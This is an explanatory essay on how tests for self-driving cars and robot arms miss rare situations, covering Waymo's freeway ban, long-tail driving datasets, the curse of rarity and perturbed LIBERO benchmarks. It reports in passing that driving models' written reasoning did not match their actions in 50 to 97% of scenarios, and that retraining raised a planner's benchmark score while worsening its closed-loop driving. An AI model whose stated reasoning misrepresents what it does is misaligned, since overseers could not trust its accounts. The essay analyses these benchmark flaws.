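# Completeness of benchmarks for embodied AI: rare cases, coverage and independent certification

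## Embodied AI, its benchmarks and the long tail of rare situations

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world, as in self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and autonomous ships. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it where two older kinds of machine overlap: the industrial robot, which has a body but little autonomy, and the chatbot or software agent, which has some autonomy but no body. They admit that the name is partly marketing and that researchers have studied robot safety for decades. The newer element is that developers train much of the machine's behaviour on data, so what it does in an unusual situation depends a good deal on whether the data included anything similar. Because the machine has mass and speed, a mistake can injure someone before anyone can correct it.

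Developers, customers and public authorities judge embodied AI systems largely by tests. The tests, like the training data, consist mostly of ordinary situations, while many serious failures come from unusual ones. The problem of benchmark completeness is whether a set of tests covers enough of these unusual situations, and whether an outsider can vouch for that coverage.

### A robotaxi and a hospital robot

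Alphabet's Waymo runs robotaxis, cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state data, that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in the United States by the end of June and were adding about 50 million each quarter. According to Waymo's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

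In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding traffic back. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, and the November incidents came after corrective action.

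The good average and the freeway ban are compatible. Construction closures take up a small share of a car's miles, so a system can fail at them again and again while its crash rate stays low. (The Route 101 incident injured nobody, according to Waymo, and so would not appear in an injury rate at all.)

PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) describes robots that carry specimens to the laboratory and move empty beds between floors. One medical assistant in Indiana used to make 10 to 15 specimen trips a day. Diligent Robotics (2026), which builds one such robot, Moxi, reports five years of operation in more than 25 hospitals, among crowded corridors, lift doors and carts. The people around the robot may be ill and unable to step aside. It also faces different rare situations from a car, such as a drip line across the corridor or a patient on the floor.

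### Datasets, benchmarks and closed-loop tests

A *training dataset* is the collection of examples a system learns from. A *test set* is a separate collection that developers use to measure how well it learned. They keep the two apart because a system trained on the test examples could score well from memory. Developers often use a smaller *validation set* to tune their choices during development. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) describes the KITScenes LongTail dataset, which divides 1,000 nine-second driving scenarios into 500 for training, 400 for testing and 100 for validation.

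A *benchmark* adds a task and a scoring rule to the data so that people can compare systems, and the scoring rule can have omissions too. NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, originally calculated its score from collisions, road departures, progress, time to collision and comfort, and gave no weight to driving in the right direction. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, built 42 pairs of closely matched trajectories in which one car of each pair went the wrong way. The wrong-way cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of the lane, but their mean score differed from that of the other cars by about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A later version of NAVSIM scores direction.

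Tests also differ in whether the system's actions have consequences. In *open-loop* testing, or replay, the system receives a recording and proposes what it would do, and a program scores the proposal, often by its distance from what the human driver did. The recording then runs on regardless. If the system would have drifted half a metre to the left, the next frame still shows the road from where the human was. In a *closed-loop test* the system's action changes what it senses next. Zhu and colleagues write the loop as

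$$u_t = \pi(z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = \Phi(z_t, u_t).$$

Here $z_t$ is all the information available to the planner at time $t$ (observations, motion, recent history), $\pi$ is the planner, $u_t$ is the movement it commands, and $\Phi$ is the process that executes the command and produces the next input. Replay omits the second equation because the next input comes from the recording regardless of $u_t$.

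Closed-loop testing can reverse an open-loop result. Reinforcement learning, here a further round of training that rewards higher scores, raised the planner Qwen-Drive's result on NAVSIM's open-loop test from 0.879 to 0.905. Zhu and colleagues then ran the planner from before and after this training in closed loop on 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half second. When the simulator moved the car exactly along each plan, the extra training lowered the score from 0.787 to 0.398 and increased road departures from 26 to 111. In an earlier set of such runs, 82.6% of the retrained planner's plans contained a slowdown, yet in 196 scenes every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment, which a tester cannot see by examining one plan at a time. The closed-loop result also depended on how the simulator moved the car. When a simulated controller and vehicle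 model carried out the plans, the extra training raised the score from 0.697 to 0.834.

Closed-loop testing also requires someone to build a simulated world that responds to the car. According to *DriveE2E* (2025), the usual problems are that people often design the scenarios by hand and that simulated road users may behave unrealistically. *DriveE2E* instead places a simulated car among recorded traffic, but that traffic does not react to the car. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway construction zones, has both real recordings and simulated scenes, but can offer closed-loop tests only on the simulated ones. A developer who has recorded a rare closure still has to rebuild it in simulation before using it for a closed-loop test.

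### Operational design domain, scenarios and the long tail

No embodied AI system works everywhere, so designers state the conditions a system is built for, such as places, weather, speeds, objects and people. These conditions are its *operational design domain* (ODD). A hospital robot's ODD might be the corridors and lifts of named buildings when the floors are dry. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) points out that a vehicle's safety depends on the conditions it actually meets, which may go beyond its ODD. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Stating in the ODD that floods were excluded would not have prevented this.

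A *scenario* describes a specific situation and how it unfolds, in enough detail for someone to replay or test it. For example, a van twelve metres ahead in the right-hand lane moves left over three seconds at 90 km/h. A *scenario category* is a named group of similar scenarios, in this case "another car cuts in". Nobody can list all scenarios, because the van could just as well be 12.1 metres ahead, but people can list and count categories. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) therefore recommends using categories to judge how complete a collection of scenarios is. A broad category hides variety, though, since "cuts in" includes both gentle merges and violent swerves.

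An *edge case* is a rare situation that the designers did not foresee or that the system handles badly, but the term is used loosely. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) treats "edge case", "corner case" and "out of distribution" as names for much the same thing, and defines them by rarity relative to a reference set of known scenarios. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines a corner case relative to the training data, so a case stops being one once it is added to that data. Rarity in this sense depends heavily on which data were collected. KITScenes LongTail, for example, classes night driving as long-tail because 88% of its scenarios come from daytime, although driving at night is common.

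The *long tail* is the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but so numerous that a fleet often meets one of them. *Dash2Sim* (2026) sorts them into rare objects (debris, animals), rare layouts (a temporary lane closure), rare behaviour (a vehicle on the wrong side of the road) and rare conditions (snow, glare), several of which may coincide.

| Group | Kinds in the group | Encounters with each kind, per million miles | Encounters with the whole group, per million miles |
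|---|---|---|---|
| Common (the car ahead brakes) | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Occasional (roadworks close a lane) | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Rare (a mattress falls off a lorry) | 5,000 | 0.1 | 500 |

Vehicles encounter some kind of rare situation every 2,000 miles, even though each particular kind occurs only once in ten million miles. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's does, would have about 25,000 such encounters per quarter, or about 270 a day.

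Suppose a developer records one million miles to build a dataset. If encounters are independent, the recordings will contain about 500 rare encounters of roughly 475 kinds, and more than 4,500 of the 5,000 kinds will be missing. A second million miles would add about 430 new kinds, along with another million common encounters. A system that handled every common encounter but failed at every rare one would still handle 99.95% of the recorded encounters correctly. Real rare situations vary more in frequency, and nobody knows how many kinds there are.

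### Coverage and completeness

*Coverage* is the share of a declared list of conditions or categories that the data or tests contain. *Completeness* means that nothing relevant is missing, including from the list itself. If the list for a hospital robot names doors, lifts, beds, trolleys and people walking, and the testers try all five, coverage is 100%. The testers still don't know what the robot does when it comes upon a patient who has fallen, because that situation wasn't on the list.

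Published lists of difficult driving situations can also leave gaps. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents a Waymo dataset of difficult driving, sorts driving logs into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, cut-ins and special vehicles, with "Others" for the remainder. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses a different list, with separate categories for surface hazards and limited visibility. A test set could include examples from all 11 of Waymo's categories without a single foggy or flooded road. The "Others" category makes the list complete only in name, because the label doesn't specify which situations it includes.

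Construction, on the other hand, was on Waymo's list about a year before the freeway ban. Even when a category is on the list and has plenty of data, the cars may still fail at the particular closures they encounter.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The developer decides whether to release a version, and can withdraw it. Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, even though the California DMV's authority ends at the state line, as Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A customer decides whether to buy or rent, as a hospital does when it orders a Moxi robot. A regulator decides where the law gives it the power. The DMV restricted Waymo's permit and will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

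Audits, certification, type approval and self-certification may all rely on *testing*, which means running the system under chosen conditions and recording what happens. Anyone with access to the system can test it, including the developer. In an *audit*, an auditor independent of the developer examines the developer's evidence and reports a judgement on it. In *certification*, an authorised body issues a certificate formally stating that a named version meets stated requirements under stated conditions. *Type approval* is approval by a public authority before sale, after that authority or a body it appoints has assessed the system; the European Union uses it for fully automated vehicles. Under *self-certification*, the manufacturer itself declares that it complies, and authorities may check afterwards, as with federal vehicle safety standards in the United States.

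A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results alone are not a safety case, because the developer also has to explain which claim each result supports and what assumptions this depends on.

"Certify" also has a narrower, statistical sense. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that sells assurance services, describes a method for calculating an upper bound on the probability of failure at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. The bound depends on assumptions, for instance that the simulator resembles the real system closely enough and that the assumed mix of operating conditions is right. It can be used as evidence in a safety case, but it is not an approval.

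The steps for showing that the tests suffice follow a natural order, illustrated here again with freeway construction. The developer first claims that a specific software version does not enter closed lanes on specified freeways at specified speeds. Testers then measure coverage, which is how many of the listed kinds of closure (cones or lorries, night or day, with or without police) appear in the data and tests. A statistician estimates how likely the next closure is to be of a kind that nobody has recorded. Engineers search driving logs and simulation for the missing kinds and test the system on what they find, in closed loop where they can. An independent auditor examines the argument and its evidence, and an authority or a customer approves or refuses.

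Someone then has to keep monitoring the system, because both roads and software change. Diligent, for example, uses its fleet's experience to update Moxi. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* that reliability is a continuing process that no single certification can settle. If monitoring reveals a failure, the developer may need to revisit the wording of the claim.

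## How driving datasets lose rare cases

Rare events can be lost at several steps between recording and publication. For example, if a mattress slides off a lorry in front of a recording car, a search program has to pick the event out of the logs, a reviewer has to agree that it is unusual, the labelling scheme has to have a category for it, and someone has to assign it to the training or test set. The finished dataset has no record of the events lost along the way, which matters to anyone judging its coverage.

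### From 6.4 million miles to 0.03%

WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of difficult driving, contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Waymo's researchers ran their selection method on a recent batch of logs to see how much driving it discards. *WOD-E2E* gives the mileage before and after the automated search, and the share that reviewers kept; the last mileage below is calculated from these figures.

| Step | Miles left | Share of all miles |
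|---|---|---|
| Driving logs | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the automated search | 6,888 | 0.1% |
| After manual review, which kept 30% | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

Some events are missing from the batch before the search starts. The earlier example used an invented rate of 0.1 encounters with a falling mattress per million miles. At that rate, a batch of this size has a 53% chance of containing none.

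The search mostly uses rules that run on automatic labels (detected objects and their tracks, predicted movements, and a map). One rule looks for a vehicle in a neighbouring lane that cuts across aggressively, another for debris such as a large box or broken glass. The search misses an event if nobody wrote a rule that fits it, or if the labelling software did not recognise the object involved. Failed recognition is probably more worrying, because the software in the car may well fail to recognise the same object. For one category, "Spotlight", the researchers used Google's Gemini model to search for particular long-tail objects, but someone still has to think of those objects first.

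Hand-written rules are the usual way to pick out rare cases from driving logs. According to *SMc2f* (2026), which proposes an automated alternative, sifting petabytes of logs by hand would take far too long. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) mentions a different trigger, Tesla's "shadow mode", which picks out moments when the human driver and the automated system behave differently. Shadow mode would miss a hazard that both overlooked.

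*WOD-E2E* does not estimate how many long-tail miles Waymo's search missed, and getting an estimate would take a lot of work. If the search missed as many as it finally yielded, about 2,070, a random sample of 10,000 discarded miles would contain about three. At 30 mph, someone would have to watch 333 hours of driving to find them.

A more sensitive search produces more false alarms. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) points out that corner cases are hard to identify with both high recall (few missed) and high precision (few false alarms). If one clip in a million shows the event, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary clip in a thousand produces about a thousand false alarms for each real case. Someone has to review them all, so there is pressure to make the detector stricter, which causes it to miss more real cases.

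Waymo's reviewers rejected 70% of what the search returned because they judged that it was not long-tail. *WOD-E2E* does not report how often two reviewers agreed, so outsiders can't tell how many of the rejected miles were false alarms and how many were rare events that looked ordinary on video.

*WOD-E2E* presents 0.03% as the frequency of long-tail situations in daily driving. More exactly, it is the share of miles that got past Waymo's rules and reviewers, and every rare event that the rules missed counts as ordinary driving in that figure. It also describes the method's yield on one batch of logs and not the contents of the published dataset. (The 4,021 segments add up to about 22 hours, although *WOD-E2E* says "approximately 12 hours". A car would have to average over 90 mph to cover 2,070 miles in that time.)

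### Three meanings of "long-tail"

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* describes how the KITScenes LongTail dataset was collected. The researchers had no robotaxi fleet's recordings to search, so they drove around south-west Germany for two years on routes with many construction zones and intersections, then picked out recordings of bad weather, road closures and accidents. To find other kinds of long-tail driving, they ranked the conditions and manoeuvres in nuScenes, an older and widely used dataset, by frequency and counted anything outside the most common 80% as long-tail. Night driving qualifies because nuScenes was recorded mostly by day. Overtaking at more than 100 km/h is routine on a German motorway, but it also qualifies because no car in nuScenes goes much above 60 km/h. KITScenes LongTail also includes some ordinary driving at intersections,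 to test whether models follow instructions.

nuReasoning, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the self-driving company Motional, started with logs that engineers had already filtered and cut them into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10, using the front camera at one frame per second. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips, which suggests that the experts reviewed roughly 24,500. Nobody reports having checked the clips that Gemini scored below 5, so the 81.72% reflects false alarms but not any difficult clips it missed.

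Unlike Waymo's rules, *nuReasoning* also requires that an unusual object or event made the recording car do something, such as brake, wait or change lanes. This excludes clips in which a mattress lies harmlessly on the verge, but it can also exclude failures. If the car passes close to a child it never detected and nothing happens, its behaviour hasn't changed, so the clip should get a low score. The front camera also misses some events, such as an ambulance coming up from behind.

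| Dataset | Size | Source | What makes a scene "long-tail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds | Waymo's driving logs | It fits a search rule, and a reviewer agrees |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios of 9 seconds | Drives in south-west Germany | Researchers selected it as challenging, or its kind is uncommon in nuScenes |
| nuReasoning | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds | Prefiltered Motional logs from several US cities | Something unusual changed the car's behaviour, and experts agree |

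An uneventful night drive could therefore count as long-tail in KITScenes but ordinary in the other two datasets. Readers can't tell what a developer's claim of good results "on the long tail" covers unless the developer names the dataset.

None of the three datasets gives the rate at which a car meets such situations. About a fifth of Motional's candidate clips made it into nuReasoning, while 0.03% of Waymo's miles made it into WOD-E2E, but both figures depend heavily on how much the data had already been filtered. *nuReasoning* states that its difficulty bands do not reflect natural frequency. Waymo's researchers tried to compare rarity across datasets by having Gemini 2.5 Pro score scenes from 0 to 100. WOD-E2E scored well above the others, with an average of about 93 for its top tenth. But these scores are a model's estimates of how rare a scene looks, and nobody has checked them against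 counts from the road.

### Labels, splits and averages

Rare cases that pass review can still be lost in labeling. WOD-E2E assigns each segment one of 11 categories, so a mattress in a construction zone is counted as either debris or construction, and the statistics don't record the combination. The category names can also mislead. Waymo's search criteria put flooded roads under "Foreign Object Debris", together with animals and broken glass, so the category counts don't show whether the dataset includes any floods. nuReasoning preserves more information by allowing several labels per clip and collecting a short description when none fits.

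Automatic measures of rarity also depend on the vocabulary. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes each scene as a set of elements and scores the rarity of an element $e$ as

$$r(e) = \log \frac{N + \alpha}{n_e + \alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $n_e$ the number that contain the element, and $\alpha$ a small constant that avoids division by zero. The score of an image is the sum over its elements, adjusted so that long lists don't win merely by being long. A camel on the road would score high. A car, a lane and a junction are all common, so a car going the wrong way through a junction would score low unless "wrong way" is itself one of the elements.

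Sometimes a dataset omits a known rare case because its format cannot represent it. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 types of long-tail situation, then dropped some, including snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, because their simulator could not easily reproduce them. Just over 50 types remained.

Developers then divide the clips into training, validation and test sets. WOD-E2E has 2,037 clips for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. If a kind of event occurred in only three clips, a random division would have a 24% chance of leaving it out of the test set and a 12% chance of leaving it out of the training set. Waymo's division is not entirely random, since some cities appear only in the test set. This is a useful check on whether a system copes with unfamiliar places, but no one can train on the events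 recorded in those cities.

Balancing a dataset's splits doesn't help much when it has so few rare cases. nuReasoning balances its splits by scenario type and difficulty, but only 0.4% of its clips fall in the highest band (9 or 10, for extremely rare and critical events). That leaves about four such clips in the private test set of 1,000, and a system could fail all four with little change to its average score.

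When rated examples are scarce, researchers also use some of the evaluation data for training. Waymo published human ratings of possible driving paths only for the validation set. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) uses 120 of the 478 rated validation frames for training and keeps the other 358 for comparing variants of its driving system.

Finally, the score reweights the cases. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score compares a planned path with three paths that people have rated from 0 to 10. A plan close enough to a rated path receives that path's score, and beyond that range the score falls steeply with distance. No plan gets less than 4, even if it turns right where all three rated paths turn left. According to *SUV* (2026), the score for the whole dataset is the mean over the 11 categories, so each category counts for one eleventh regardless of how many test clips it has or how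 often it occurs on the road.

Equal weights keep the common categories from dominating the average, but a planner can still get a high average while doing badly in one category. A planner that scored 8.5 in ten categories and the minimum of 4 in every construction scene would average 8.09, which would have been the best published result until October 2026.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng, engineers who work on self-driving cars, argue that rare events are hard to learn from even when the data includes them. They call this the "curse of rarity" and trace it to the way neural networks learn.

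Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of $n$ examples, works out for each one how a parameter should change to improve the result (the gradient), and averages:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i.$$

Here $Y_i$ is the gradient from example $i$. Now divide all situations into ordinary ones and safety-critical ones, and let $\rho$ be the fraction that are critical. Liu and Feng assume that the gradients from ordinary examples average out to zero. One could then set every ordinary gradient to zero and keep only the critical ones:

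$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \, \mathbb{1}[\text{example } i \text{ is critical}].$$

Both estimates have the same expected value, since the ordinary examples contributed nothing on average. But in any finite batch the ordinary gradients don't cancel exactly, and what is left over is noise. If critical and ordinary gradients are about equally large, nearly all the noise comes from the ordinary examples, because there are so many more of them. Liu and Feng prove that in this case

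$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{\mu}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}).$$

If one example in a million is critical, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance, and the program would need about a million times as many examples to make it equally precise. In practice, with batches of 1,000 examples, 999 batches out of 1,000 would contain no critical example at all. (Liu and Feng write that the variance grows "exponentially" with rarity, but they define rarity as the number of zeros in $1/\rho$. In terms of the frequency itself, the variance grows in inverse proportion.)

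Liu and Feng acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. Equal gradient sizes are most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random, but many current driving models start from a pretrained language model. Ordinary driving also teaches a car things it needs in an emergency, such as how it responds to the brakes. The factor of a million is therefore better read as an illustration than as a measurement. The direction of the effect still seems hard to dispute. Liu and Feng report that standard methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception often involves ratios above a million to 1. The problem also gets worse as the car gets safer, because it produces fewer critical events to learn from.

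Training only on the critical examples requires someone to identify them. In an earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) warned that collecting crashes is not enough. The network also needs near misses to learn how crashes are avoided, and even a recording of a crash includes stretches before anything critical happens. Selecting the right examples therefore still depends on the search rules and reviewers. If they overlook a critical event, filtering removes even the very faint signal it gives in the full logs.

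### What more data cures

More driving helps with events that the search can recognise. With ten times the miles, Waymo could expect about ten times as many clips of cyclists losing control. It would also encounter some kinds of event for the first time, and statisticians can estimate how many kinds remain unseen. But rare events would still make up the same proportion of the data, and *Dash2Sim* notes that they become increasingly expensive to collect. At Waymo's rates, a hundred times as many miles would leave reviewers with almost 690,000 miles to look through.

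Collecting more miles does not fix a missing rule, because the same search overlooks the same things however long it runs. It also does not change where the cars drive. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) argues that company datasets reflect where firms choose to operate, which sensors they use and what they are able to release. NVIDIA's large dataset covers 25 countries, but all except the United States are in Europe. The paper also finds that researchers concentrate on a few of the hundreds of existing driving datasets, so some of the missing variety may already be in datasets that few people use.

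Experiments suggest that well-chosen data helps, though the gains vary widely. On an internal Waymo test, training a baseline planner on the WOD-E2E examples raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22. The gain in *nuReasoning* was much larger. A planner trained on NAVSIM, which is mostly ordinary driving, scored 52.63 out of 100 on nuReasoning's test set, while one trained on nuReasoning's own clips scored 64.98. The researchers note that some of that difference may come from matching cameras and scoring methods.

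They also tested whether their dataset had too many work zones. When they limited these to 20% of the training clips, their best planner's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. Work zones vary so much that the planner may still have been learning from additional examples. However, the limit also made the training set smaller, which could also explain the drop.

### How models score

The best published score on WOD-E2E rose from 7.986 in Waymo's 2025 paper to 8.079 in *DriveMA* (2026) and 8.135 in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*. Waymo's raters treated 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so the average plan now looks acceptable. The average is a poor measure of the worst plans, however, and the smaller version of DriveMA scored 7.251 on the harder Spotlight scenes, against 8.060 overall. A gain of 0.6 points in a single category could account for the last improvement of 0.056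 points. *WOD-E2E* gives the planner AutoVLA 7.556, while *HERMES* (2026) lists it at 6.94, so it is safer to compare figures from the original source where possible.

Results on KITScenes LongTail are worse. The best model, Alpamayo 2, had a mean score of 5.06 out of 10 without training on the dataset, and most others scored between 3 and 5. Alpamayo 2's median was 3.5, the score given to a smooth plan that matches none of the reference paths, so it did no better than that in at least half of the scenarios.

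Liu and Feng hoped that models able to reason would need fewer examples of rare events, much as people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. The evidence since then is mixed. On KITScenes LongTail, most of the driving models that write out their reasoning beat the older planners. Yet across the ten reasoning models tested, the written reasoning did not match what the model did in 50 to 97% of scenarios, and Alpamayo 2 scored slightly higher (5.10) when the researchers hid its reasoning from the part that plans the path. On nuReasoning, training with explanations of good driving raised the planner's score from 64.98 to 73.09, but a version of the planner that wrote out its reasoning while driving scored no better and ran about eight times slower. The explanations seem to work mainly as richer training labels, which people or models can write only for events that reached the dataset.

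## How robot datasets and benchmarks lose rare cases

Waymo starts with millions of miles of ordinary driving and discards nearly all of them, but researchers who train robot arms have hardly any recordings of ordinary life to choose from. Anyone can copy text and pictures from the internet, but robot arms learn from recordings that pair camera images with motor commands, which only robots produce. A few companies, such as Diligent, have fleets of robots, but people made most public robot-arm datasets by operating or scripting a robot specifically to produce data. Rare events tend to be missing from these datasets before any search or review begins, because nobody staged them.

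### Staged demonstrations

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch et al., 2024) is one of the most varied datasets of robot arms at work. Fifty people at 13 institutions took a year to record its 350 hours, in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. Waymo's fleet, at an average speed of 30 mph, accumulates 350 hours of driving about every half hour.

The operator wheels a desk with the arm on it into a scene such as an office kitchen, positions two cameras (a third is on the arm's wrist) and types in the tasks that the scene allows. For each recording, a program picks one of these tasks at random, which stops operators from favouring easy ones. The operator then makes the arm do the task using the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset. The program also occasionally prompts the operator to change the lighting, nudge the desk, or add and remove objects. After about 20 minutes, or up to 100 recordings,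 the operator moves on to another scene.

These rules produce real variety, and operators were encouraged to look for clutter. But an operator had to think of every task. The protocol also treats an operator in the camera's view as a mistake to prevent. This keeps the data clean, but a robot in a working kitchen would often encounter a hand reaching past its gripper, and DROID would show this mostly by accident.

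It's hard to find out how often rare cases appear in robot datasets. Khazatsky and colleagues analyse the variety of tasks, objects, scenes, camera viewpoints and places where the arm touches things. None of these analyses would show whether the recordings include a bystander, a worn gripper or someone interrupting the task, and a spill would show up only if an instruction happened to mention it.

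DROID, at least, includes failed attempts in its release. Operators marked about 16,000 recordings as unsuccessful, roughly 17% of the total. These don't count towards the advertised 76,000, so a developer who trains only on the advertised set gets no examples of failure. The recorded failures also come from people operating the robot with a controller, and a trained robot may fail in ways that no human operator would, such as closing its gripper on an object that isn't there.

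In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, the Panasonic researcher Ando argues that logs of failures, near misses, human interventions and calibration drift may matter more for deployable robots than further successful runs. Ando does not measure this, but the argument fits the curse of rarity, because runs that go wrong are scarce.

### Sixty datasets and 22 bodies

Pooling datasets from different laboratories can fill one laboratory's gaps with another's data, but it can't supply an event that none of them recorded. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one collection of over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, ranging from single arms to four-legged machines. Most of the skills belong to the pick-and-place family, and others, such as wiping and assembling, are less common.

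The number of tasks in such a collection also depends on how a task is defined, so anyone using it to measure coverage has to give the definition. O'Neill and colleagues report 527 skills and 160,266 tasks. Khazatsky and colleagues count each distinct verb in the instructions as one task, which gives 217 tasks for a version of the same collection with 1.4 million recordings and 86 for their own dataset.

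Cars all steer and brake, but robots differ in their joints, grippers and cameras. To train one model on many robots, O'Neill and colleagues expressed every robot's commands as seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far it is open. But the numbers are target positions in some datasets and speeds in others, and the axes may point in different directions, so the same command can move two robots quite differently. If one laboratory has recorded a wet glass slipping from a two-fingered gripper, it isn't obvious how much a robot with a different hand and a different camera view could learn from the recording.

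Experiments by O'Neill and colleagues suggest that some skills carry over from one robot's data to another robot. They tested a Google robot on skills that its own data lacked but another robot's data contained. The model succeeded in 27.3% of trials when trained on the Google robot's data alone, 75.8% with the pooled data, and 42.8% when the other robot's dataset was removed from the pool. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, however, pooling made almost no difference (61% with it, 62% without). The training used nine of the 22 robot bodies in the full collection, and the researchers did not test whether the model could control a robot absent from its training data. An evaluator should therefore be reluctant to credit a new robot with an older one's results, even if both run the same model.

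DROID avoids the problem by using the same arm everywhere, at the price of covering only that arm.

### LIBERO and its perturbed versions

Researchers mostly compare robot-arm models in simulation, and the usual benchmark is LIBERO, a set of 40 tabletop tasks such as picking up a can of alphabet soup and putting it in a basket. The models are typically *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. A standard test runs each task 50 times and resets the scene before each run, so a robot that pushes a cup to the edge of the table in one run never has to deal with it in the next.

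Many VLAs now score above 95% on LIBERO, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and success conditions. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see.

Zhou and colleagues tested three models, OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, changing one thing at a time, which could be the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Success rates above 90% fell, mostly to zero, when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task slightly. The best result after these changes was 38%, from $\pi_{0.5}$ on one group of tasks with moved objects. Success rates fell less when the instruction was reworded or the objects looked different. But when the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing that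 the robot was supposed to fetch, the arm reached for its usual place and grasped the air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still fetched the salad dressing.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran a broader study with ten models and seven kinds of change. These are the success rates, in per cent, of three of the models that did well on the original tasks:

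| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

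Three models that looked interchangeable on LIBERO have quite different weaknesses on LIBERO-Plus. The camera may move to twice its original distance or swing far around the scene, which is more than the modest change Fei and colleagues describe. Scores depend heavily on the size and mix of the changes. $\pi_0$ keeps 70.4% under "layout" on LIBERO-Plus, although it scored zero with moved objects in one part of LIBERO-PRO. This is partly because LIBERO-Plus also counts adding irrelevant objects as a layout change, and those objects have little effect on most models.

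The small drop for reworded instructions also needs careful interpretation. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, and on one of the four groups of tasks it did about as well as before. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. The model had passed the rewording test largely by ignoring the instructions, but an assessor who saw only the 81.5% would probably conclude that it understands them well.

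### Have the models memorised the layout?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models replay memorised movements, and the grasp at the missing bottle certainly looks like memorisation. But when Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success fell to nearly zero, so the models use what they see to some extent. Black images are unlike anything in training, though, so they might disrupt even a model that mostly works from memory. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a larger follow-up involving several of the LIBERO-PRO researchers, repeats the observations about missing objects and meaningless instructions but says that they do not by themselves establish memorisation.

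In the standard test, the bottle always stands in the same place, so a model that looks for it and a model that goes to its usual position get the same score. Someone judging the benchmark doesn't need to know which of these a given model does.

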